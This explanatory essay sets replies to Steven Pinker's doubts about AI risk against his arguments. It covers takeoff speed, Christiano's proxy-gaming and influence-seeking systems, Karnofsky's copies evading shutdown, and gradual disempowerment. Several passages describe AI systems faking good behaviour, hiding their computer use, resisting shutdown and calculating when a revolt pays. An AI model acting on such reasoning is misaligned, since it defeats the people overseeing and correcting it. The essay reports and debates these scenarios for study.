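# AI takeover without an intelligence explosion: replies to Steven Pinker

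## What Pinker argued about a runaway intelligence explosion

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that a runaway cycle of AI self-improvement is a fantasy, and that without it AI is a technology like any other. His critics reply that AI systems with the wrong goals could take control of society even if their abilities grow gradually.

An *intelligence explosion*, or "foom", is a runaway process in which AI improves AI so fast that it soon far exceeds human ability. *Recursive self-improvement* is a wider idea, because it may or may not run away. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, defines it as AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. Suppose each generation of systems designs the next, and the first round takes a year. If every later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years,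 so any number of generations fits into two years. If every round takes a year, new generations arrive annually. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the rounds lengthen and progress slows, even with AI doing all the work. Many people in AI safety expect a strong speed-up. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes their view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and that the feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable people.

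*Misalignment* means that a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. It can happen without an intelligence explosion, and even in a system that isn't very intelligent.

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. People measure its speed in different ways, so a "slow" takeoff can mean different things. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives two of the measures. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year (and likewise over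 eight years before it first doubles within two).

Output that doubles in T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. At 3% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the world economy, output takes about 23 years to double. At 19%, it would become more than fifty times larger in that time. So a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense is very fast by ordinary standards, and it could be over within a decade, which Bostrom would call moderate.

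History gives some support for expecting a slow takeoff rather than a fast one. AI Impacts went through estimates of gross world product and found only two apparent cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. One fell between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The other probably fell between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, a period for which records are sparse. This history gives no reason to expect 3% growth to continue, and rejecting foom does not show that change will come at a comfortable pace.

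### The case against foom

Pinker's argument is easiest to follow in *We’re told to fear robots*, a spring 2018 Popular Science article adapted from the book. He argues against a scenario in which an AI thinks millions of times faster than people, uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and leaves us powerless from the moment someone switches it on.

That story depends on a single quantity that can keep rising, and Pinker denies that there is one. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning separate modules, each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People are equipped to find food, win friends and bring up children. A computer may be equipped to recognise faces, or to simulate the climate, which no person can do, and still be unable to charm a mate. Because different problems require different knowledge, he thinks it makes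 little sense to ask when a machine will "exceed human-level intelligence". *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023* (2023) reproduces remarks in which he still held this view, calling general intelligence as incoherent as a "general machine" and predicting that we would probably always have "devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others".

If Pinker is right, getting better at designing chips would not make a system better at persuading voters or running an army. This is a strong reason to doubt that an all-purpose mind will appear overnight. It is a weaker reason to doubt a narrower loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because that would require only the gadgets that AI research uses.

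Pinker next argues that believers in foom have confused a future AI with Laplace's demon, the imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates everything else from there. A real intelligence, he says, has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them. "Understanding does not obey Moore's Law", he writes, meaning the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. When he restated the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he added that physical events set the pace of this cycle of explanation and testing.

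Time spent waiting for experiments limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose that half the time in some line of research goes to waiting for experiments and half to thinking. An infinitely fast thinker would then only double the speed of the research. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the speed would increase tenfold. Pinker's point is strong in medicine, where a trial may have to follow patients for years. In AI research, most experiments are themselves computations, so researchers wait for chips and electricity instead.

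Pinker cites the computer scientist Ramez Naam on that delay. Naam asks the reader to imagine being a superintelligent AI that runs on microprocessors and instantly thinks up a faster one. Somebody then has to make it, in a fabrication plant that consumes enormous amounts of energy, takes in materials from all over the world, and needs a tightly controlled interior with airlocks, filters and specialised equipment. Each of these things takes time to acquire, transport, house, power and test. Naam concludes that "the real world has gotten in the way of your upward spiral".

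This is probably Pinker's best reason for doubting a sudden explosion. It doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, and it would hold even for an AI that was brilliant at everything. But Naam is talking about better hardware, and an AI might also find better software for the chips its owners already have. And if each round of improvement has to wait for a new factory, the rounds will take years instead of the hours that believers in foom imagine, but they may still continue.

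Finally, Pinker argued that recent successes in AI had come from faster chips and bigger data, not from a better understanding of how intelligence works. He called each system an "idiot savant": a captioning program described an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and a game-playing program could not handle a slight change in the scoring rules. He wrote that "though the programs will surely get better, there are no signs of foom," and that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build a general AI. Unlike his points about knowledge and factories, these observations describe AI in a particular year and can go out of date.

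### From "no foom" to "like any other technology"

The replies attack Pinker's next claim, that once we put the fantasies aside, "artificial intelligence is like any other technology". He says engineers develop it in increments, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before using it, and keep adjusting it for efficacy and safety. He borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has himself warned about losing control of AI. Civil engineers have no special term for bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge.

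Pinker reasons roughly that AI will improve gradually, that people test and correct technologies that improve gradually, and that they will therefore find and correct the dangerous faults in AI before those faults do lasting harm. His arguments against foom support only the first claim. A reader could accept all of them, including what he says about Naam's factories, and still doubt that tests would reveal the faults that matter, or that anyone would act on the results in time.

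Pinker bases the conclusion on more than foom, though. In the 2018 text he lists foom alongside "digital megalomania", instant omniscience and perfect control of every molecule in the universe. In the 2019 essay he leaves foom out of the list and draws the same conclusion in nearly the same words.

In 2019 Pinker also supported this step with evidence from the history of safety engineering. He writes that Western societies around 1900 tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to write regulations, invent devices and change designs. Death rates from such accidents have since fallen by more than 95%, often by 99%, from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker complains that people who predict AI disaster write as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers will one morning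 "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines".

The safety record is good, and anyone who predicts that people will be careless with AI has to explain why they would be much more careless with it than they now are with aircraft. But engineers built this record by learning from accidents that had already happened, that people could count, and that left the survivors free to change the rules. Pinker doesn't separately argue that AI failures would be like this, and his critics deny that all of them would.

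### Arguments that do not depend on foom

Three of Pinker's other arguments would apply however quickly AI developed. The best known is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He compares the fear that a very smart machine will enslave us to the fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will start carrying off cattle. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A designed system could just as well resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

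Pinker is right that intelligence does not by itself produce ambition, so an intelligent agent need not become a conqueror. But some method of training might still produce one that does, and a system might seek power because power is useful for some mundane purpose.

He also argues that without human cooperation, even an AI with a will to power "would remain an impotent brain in a vat". In the 2019 version he connects this with Naam's point that, to improve itself, a superintelligence would need faster processors, the infrastructure to feed them, and robots to act on the world, none of which it could get unless its victims worked to give it control of much of the engineered world. He advises against building a malevolent, tamper-proof computer that is always on. This dependence on people is a serious obstacle for an AI that has to seize its resources, but hardly one for an AI whose owners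 supply them willingly because it is useful, which is how Christiano's account of a gradual takeover begins.

Pinker also discusses stories in which an AI takes an instruction too literally. In one, an AI told to hold the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. In another, an AI asked for paper clips turns all reachable matter, including people, into paper clips. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they need humans clever enough to build an omnipotent machine yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and a machine that can rewire brains yet makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intention are part of intelligence, not extras that an engineer might forget to install.

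Today's chatbots seldom misunderstand a plain request, which supports Pinker's last point. But his objection covers only failures of understanding. A misaligned system may know what its makers wanted and still pursue something else, as a dishonest employee does.

By 2023 Pinker was also objecting to the method of those who believe in AI catastrophe. In a dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania, reprinted in part in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he says they add one dubious assumption to another until they are far beyond anything experience supports. The arithmetic supports this objection, since five independent steps with a 70% chance each have a joint probability of only about 17%. It is also why a takeover without an intelligence explosion deserves separate treatment. The explosion is one of the most dubious steps, and an argument that doesn't need it has one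 less source of doubt.

### Pinker's position in 2026

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), arguing that staged debates reward zingers over truth. The letter's subtitle describes the dangers of AI as real and "doomerism" as possibly counterproductive. In the letter, Pinker stands by his view that most of the doomers' scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one about paper clips.

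He also stands by his account of intelligence. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes the first of four arguments from the letter, in which Pinker again describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. (Alexander answers that each generation of AI has nonetheless been smarter than the last.)

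On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement against the company, which makes the Claude models. Pinker is the first listed signatory. The signatories call Anthropic's conduct a reckless bid for power and accuse it of racing to be first with AI that improves itself, although the company has itself warned that such AI might escape human control or put power in too few hands.

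Pinker's signature does not show that he believes the warning about escape from human control, since the warning is Anthropic's own and a signatory can condemn the company for ignoring it either way. Constantin notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI and range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. Still, in 2018 Pinker knew of no project to build a general AI, and he has now put his name to the charge that a leading company is racing to build AI that improves itself.

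Five days later, Pinker (2026) published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then finds people in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker treats this as an example of the thinking he had doubted in *Enlightenment Now*. He notes that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange, reports that Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points" and still thinks the machines' reliance on human-built chips and human-generated electricity makes an apocalypse less likely. According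 to Robbins, both men think AI is dangerous and want regulation, but neither wants a ban.

"AI 2027" describes a fast takeoff. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, summarises the mechanism as its authors restated it in November 2026: an AI that can match the staff of an AI laboratory arrives in 2027, begins improving itself, and starts an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. Pinker's older objections, especially Naam's, apply directly to this part. They apply less well to what follows, where the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" and spreads its factories and solar panels around a contented population. By then people trust the AI, and it has the cooperation that, on Pinker's account, it needs to do anything.

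## How AI could take control without an intelligence explosion

Scott Alexander's open letter of 6 October 2026 gives the shortest reply to Pinker. Alexander writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just before reaching human level. Alexander adds that the argument "requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

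Williams notes that believers in imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Alexander's argument needs only the first view. Later generations of AI still end up ahead of us whether each one takes one year or ten to develop, and whether people or machines design it.

Pinker could answer that "more intelligent" means little if intelligence is a collection of separate gadgets. Alexander replies that abilities rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. Some of this may come from companies training each model on more of everything. But even without a general factor of intelligence, the argument holds if machines surpass people at more and more things, eventually including the skills on which control depends.

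Human ability doesn't look like a natural stopping place for AI, either. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. However, a program can practise Go against itself millions of times because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and running a company offers no comparable way to practise.

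Alexander makes the case about ceilings at more length in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens.) He accepts that trends flatten, as the airspeed record did at about 3,500 km/h, but shows that forecasters often announce the flattening too early. For a trend that nobody understands, he suggests assuming that it will last about as long as it already has. On one version of this rule, a trend that has run for 7 years has a chance of 7/(7 + s) of running for at least s more. If the present era of AI progress began in 2019, it has an even chance of lasting another seven years, and a chance of 2/9, or 22%, of ending within two. The rule is for people who know nothing about the mechanism, and it doesn't predict how capable AI will be when the trend stops.

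*AI 2027*, a scenario that includes an intelligence explosion, credits Alexander with rewriting its content in an engaging style. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), he explains how the scenario avoids the delays of building factories. Smarter researchers can get more out of the chips they already have, and these gains compound until AI reaches superintelligence in about a year. He also describes what would happen if the sceptics were right about the delays. AI would get a little more intelligent, automate a little more of the economy, including the chip factories, and use that to improve further, in a gradual takeoff lasting decades. Refuting the intelligence explosion would therefore refute the timetable of *AI 2027*, but not the argument in the letter.

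Pinker's earlier critics concentrated on other faults. In 2018 the existential-risk scholar Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, wrote a long rebuttal of the book's chapter on existential threats, mainly criticizing its out-of-context quotations, poorly vetted sources and straw men. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recommended Torres's work and made similar complaints. He also recalled explaining to Pinker, on a panel in 2017, the difference between an AI's final goals and its instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to the final ones. That distinction is a reply to Pinker's claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, but Häggström's post doesn't argue that gradual progress could also end badly.

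Alexander's argument, on its own, supports only the claim that machines could become more capable than people. A reader could accept it and still expect humans to stay in charge, since shareholders often control companies full of people cleverer than themselves.

### Getting what we measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people might lose control in a catastrophe with two parts, neither of which requires an AI that improves itself. Christiano argues that the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else is probably wrong. Pinker rejects much the same image, though Christiano does not name him.

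Part I begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to test whether her victory would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a system to improve its score, is a very powerful way to reach measurable goals. To use it for other goals, people have to supply a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, such as profit for value to customers or reported crime for actual crime.

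In a hypothetical city, 1,000 crimes happen each year and victims report 60% of them. Officials ask an AI system to find the policy that most reduces the number of reports.

| Policy | Crimes | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Better policing | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Discouraging reports | 1,050 | 40% | 420 |

The system will choose to discourage reports, although this leaves the city with 150 more crimes than better policing would. Crime could rise to almost 1,350 before the choice changed, since 40% of 1,350 is 540. The system only has to try enough policies to find that longer forms and slower replies reduce the number of reports. It can do this without being malicious or misunderstanding what the officials meant. Officials can also discourage reports without AI, and Christiano claims that machine learning will amplify this existing tendency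 in institutions.

The city could respond by banning the longer forms and adding a yearly survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime. The survey would track actual crime more closely until the system found policies that change the answers, perhaps by intimidating people or giving them a false sense of security. Christiano expects fixes of this kind to work for a while. But as the system becomes more complex, people can no longer judge whether a fix has worked. They hand that job to AI as well and train it by trial and error against another measurable target, so it too learns to improve the measurement rather than what the measurement was meant to track.

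Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while, and intellectuals will argue, with good reasons on both sides, about whether the purposes that AI systems pursue are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows AI down will fall behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning will gradually become unable to compete with manipulation that improves by trial and error, and people will lose any real ability to steer society. He calls this "going out with a whimper".

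The beginning of this story is easy to believe because it is familiar from ordinary bureaucracy, but the end is much more speculative. Societies have long lived with bad measures and have often replaced them, so the argument depends on societies becoming permanently unable to replace them fast enough.

### Systems that seek influence

Part II adds a more dangerous possibility, that training will produce *influence-seeking systems*, which act to keep or extend their own power, whatever their final goal. Suppose two systems understand the world well, but one just tries to do its work while the other wants influence and has worked out that doing good work is the way to get it. They behave alike during training and earn the same score, so training doesn't favor the honest one. Training is a process of selection, like natural selection, and its designers choose the score but not the motive behind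 a system's behavior. It could therefore produce the kind of ambition that Pinker traces to natural selection in humans and expects designed systems to lack.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different final goals would give a system a reason to do so, and few would match what its makers intended. But training changes systems a little at a time, so it might instil roughly the right goals before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have them. He finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it. He offers no measurements to support these judgements.

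Testing may not solve the problem. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. To catch a system that is pretending, inspectors need to understand something that it doesn't. Once AI systems can outthink human inspectors, the inspectors will have to be AI systems too, and the same kind of training could make them seek influence as well.

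At first these systems gain influence by being useful. They earn money for their owners and give sensible advice, so more people consult them. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might resist attempts to shut it down. People would understand the danger in general terms but struggle to say how large it was, and precautions would be expensive. They might not act without a *warning shot*, a failure serious enough to prompt action but small enough to recover from. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them.

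Meanwhile, society comes to depend on AI systems. Suppose an influence-seeking system values the influence it can keep by behaving well at 10, the influence it would have after a successful revolt at 100, and a failed revolt at 0. Revolt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. While people can switch the system off and manage without it, that chance is close to zero and the system behaves perfectly. As banks, power grids and armies come to rely on such systems, the chance gradually rises. Once it passes 10%, the system's behaviour changes abruptly, even though the technology is the same. If one system's revolt makes recovery harder, it also improves the others' chances, so several may revolt at about the same time.

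Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when society would first be unable to recover. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail in response to the shock and make it worse. Conditions become unlike those other systems were trained on, so more of them fail, and frightened people make mistakes too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar gradual loss of control, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

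Christiano calls this ending "going out with a bang". Its immediate effects might look much like those of any other collapse of a complicated system, but the survivors would share the world with influence-seeking systems too sophisticated for them to remove. The same result could also come quietly. Military leaders might one day give an order that isn't carried out, then discover that the machinery they would use to restore their authority doesn't respond either.

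Christiano writes that faster progress makes all these problems worse and that a fast takeoff could be a major risk factor, but he is "scared even if we have several years". His story assumes that people use AI widely across the economy before they lose control of it. If takeoff were fast enough, they wouldn't have time to, and he would expect something closer to the stock image, with the same basic problems arising inside a single AI laboratory. He also concedes that any precise account of a future catastrophe is very unlikely to be right in its details.

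### Numbers in place of superior intelligence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no more capable than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

Karnofsky's estimate relies on the fact that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about five billion, so the copies would equal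 about 6% of it, within his range of 5–10%.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power and training took the same amount, there would be only 30 million copies, less than 1% of the working-age population. On the other hand, a copy that works at human speed around the clock puts in more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

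Karnofsky treats several hundred million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, which might bring their number into the billions. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same chips, which he notes could lead to a feedback loop and explosive growth in their numbers. Even without that explosive growth, there would still be several hundred million workers of human ability.

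Karnofsky argues that AIs might avoid being switched off by persuading, paying or threatening human allies to rent servers for them, or by making a company's computers appear to be doing normal work while using them for something else. Until they had somewhere safe from shutdown, they would mostly behave themselves and wait, just as people planning a revolution avoid small, hopeless attacks on the government. He says Christiano's account covers this kind of scenario in more detail.

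Karnofsky explicitly sets aside why the AIs would turn against people and asks what would happen if they did. His argument about their power weakens the idea that only a superintelligence could be dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect a revolt.

### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe scenarios in which nobody has to revolt. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also argue that economies and states need people, and that this need protects human interests even when nobody is thinking about them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Someone can buy a coffee because many people gain from growing,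 transporting and making it, and the customer has money mainly because somebody finds the customer's work useful.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including the work that displaced workers might otherwise move to. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. Employers and students would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make human workers even less competitive. Wages would become a smaller share of the economy, and people would have less influence as consumers.

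A similar change could happen in government. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, but that reason would be much weaker if the state got its revenue from taxing AI profits. Companies that gain from automation could spend some of their profits persuading governments and the public to allow more of it, so people's loss of economic influence would also make political resistance harder. Oppressive governments in the past still needed people to run them, and collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove even this limit.

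For a long time, people might not feel poorer. Suppose households receive 80 units of income in an economy of 100, and later receive 160 in an economy of 1,000. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 80% to 16%, and most of the economy now serves something other than households. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

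Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership of the machines, redistribution through taxes or a universal basic income might keep people comfortable. They doubt that these would keep people in control, because AI would make decisions too quickly, and on too large a scale, for the nominal owners to supervise. They claim less about AI than Christiano does, since their scenario could happen even if every system did what its immediate user asked, but they claim more about society, because laws, elections and property rights would all have to fail to protect people once their work lost its value.

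### The premises they share

Each of these routes requires AI to become able to do most of the work through which people now control society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. However, a pause of some years would only delay disempowerment. Progress would have to stop permanently, before AI could replace people in this work, to rule it out.

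The systems must also gain control of money, infrastructure or weapons. Kulveit and colleagues, like Christiano, expect people to hand these over because it is profitable and their competitors are doing the same. Karnofsky expects this too, but adds that if people were more cautious, a single AI might still break into enough servers to start copying itself.

The systems must then act in ways people don't want. Christiano attributes this to a bad proxy for what people want or to systems that seek influence, while Karnofsky simply assumes hostile goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it can happen in markets and governments even if each AI follows its instructions. Pinker's complaint about piling one assumption on another applies here too, because all of these conditions must hold at once.

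Finally, people must fail to fix the problem while they still can, because they don't notice it, can't agree on what to do, or depend too much on what AI provides to give it up. The history of safety engineering, which Pinker cites, is evidence against this premise.

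## Whether gradual progress would leave time to correct mistakes

Pinker expects people to find and fix dangerous faults in AI, as they have in other machines, and his critics doubt it. Some simple arithmetic shows why rejecting foom doesn't settle the matter. The total risk of an AI takeover is

P(explosion) × risk with an explosion + P(no explosion) × risk without one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of AI takeover is 20% with an intelligence explosion and 10% without one. For someone who gives an explosion a 50% chance, the total risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. If Pinker persuades that person that the chance is only 10%, the total falls to 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%. If the person became certain that there would be no explosion, the total would still be 10%. But if the risk without an explosion is zero, lowering the chance of an explosion from 50% to 10% cuts the total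 from 10% to 2%.

Pinker's conclusion therefore depends on the second risk being small, and only some of his arguments against foom give reason to think it is. Naam's point about factories concerns speed, so it is evidence only against an explosion. But if intelligence is a collection of gadgets, AI might also stay worse than people at some of the skills a takeover requires, which would lower both risks. Williams, who shares much of this scepticism, thinks the sceptics' arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale.

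### Slow adoption as a safeguard

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues in detail that the second risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that capability has to turn into power. It takes time to build products from a new AI method, and more time for organisations to change how they work to use them. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

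Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies could expand testing on real roads only gradually. Companies that hurried did worse. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

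In reply to the paper-clip story, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system control of anything important. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would be harder to catch. They call this kind of deception an engineering problem, and say developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for it. They would also limit the damage with audits, automatic cut-outs and restrictions on what each system can access.

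"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't claim to show that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. It calls the risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. It compares the risk to that from the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

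One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The example shows that gradual deployment can expose faults that testing misses. But hospitals could see this fault only because patients developed sepsis whatever the tool predicted, which gave them an independent check.

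*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful adopters, although the boldest will set the pace of adoption. Doctors started asking ChatGPT for advice without waiting for their hospitals to approve a sepsis tool, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. It also notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with AI companies in 2025, and that the companies themselves use their latest models almost immediately. A doctor who consults ChatGPT still makes the decision, so the 76% figure shows rapid use more than loss of control. The military contracts are a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because their analysis explicitly excludes military AI.

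*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) explains that its argument about slow adoption concerns jobs. Slow adoption doesn't protect against people who misuse AI, because an attacker needn't wait for an organisation to change how it works. An AI system that had escaped its owners' control wouldn't need to wait either. Against misuse, the paper relies on stronger defences throughout society, but it calls the US government's efforts so far "underwhelming" and doesn't predict a smooth transition by default.

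### Delegating to something smarter

The economist Robin Hanson criticised Christiano's account on different grounds in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have long studied cases where one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do work the principal can't fully observe. The agent can exploit what it knows to get more than the minimum it would accept for the job, and economists call the extra an *agency rent*. Hanson finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in proportion to the work. If an agent produces 100 and keeps 10, one twice as productive would produce 200 and keep 20, raising the principal's share from 90 to 180.

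Hanson read Christiano as predicting that smarter agents would take so much more that people would end up worse off, and he knew of nothing in the literature to support this. Economic models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as smart as possible, yet the rents in these models are typically modest. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king would be worse off with more capable ministers.

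Christiano replied that he hadn't predicted unusually large rents (quoted in Carlier and Davidson's 2020 review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*). He said that ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and that people, until then the only superpower, would have a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

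Modest rents could matter if AI systems save a larger share of their income than people do. In the example above, suppose people spend 85 of their 90 and save 5, while the AI systems save all of their 10. The AI systems would then accumulate two-thirds of the savings, although people received nine-tenths of the income. This assumes that AI systems can keep what they gain, which is far from obvious when their owners can take the money or switch them off after each task.

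Carlier and Davidson conclude that the principal-agent literature provides little evidence for or against Christiano's account. It covers how much an agent can extract from a job (its agency rent), but not what the agent does with those gains. If an agent buys a gun with its wages and shoots the principal, that harm isn't part of the rent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and that courts enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

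In the discussion below the review, Hanson replied that he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with Christiano's side, and that anyone can object to a theory by complaining about its assumptions. This is a fair defence of economics, but because the research has hardly studied weaker principals, it shows neither that smarter agents are dangerous nor that the risk is small. Later work applies the theory to AI more directly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on both the economics and the law of agency, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers AI agents whose goals may conflict with those of the system supervising them.

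In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson's example of the young king with real ones. Richard III, for instance, was the protector of the young Edward V of England before he deposed him and probably had him killed. Armstrong argues that economists find modest rents because they study settings where strong institutions punish agents who go too far. The deposed kings show that an agent's restraint can depend on who is able to punish it, but they can't show that cleverer advisers are more dangerous, since a list of them leaves out the kings whose advisers stayed loyal.

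Carlier and Davidson think people would promptly stop using AI systems if they couldn't hold the systems to their agreements. That would be a powerful safeguard, but only if people noticed the problem and were able to stop.

### Noticing a fault and acting on it

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a technology whose faults have been hard to correct. Critics have blamed its recommendation algorithms for many harms, but researchers still disagree about the evidence, and regulators have been slow to act. When a self-driving car crashes, by contrast, it is fairly clear which product failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

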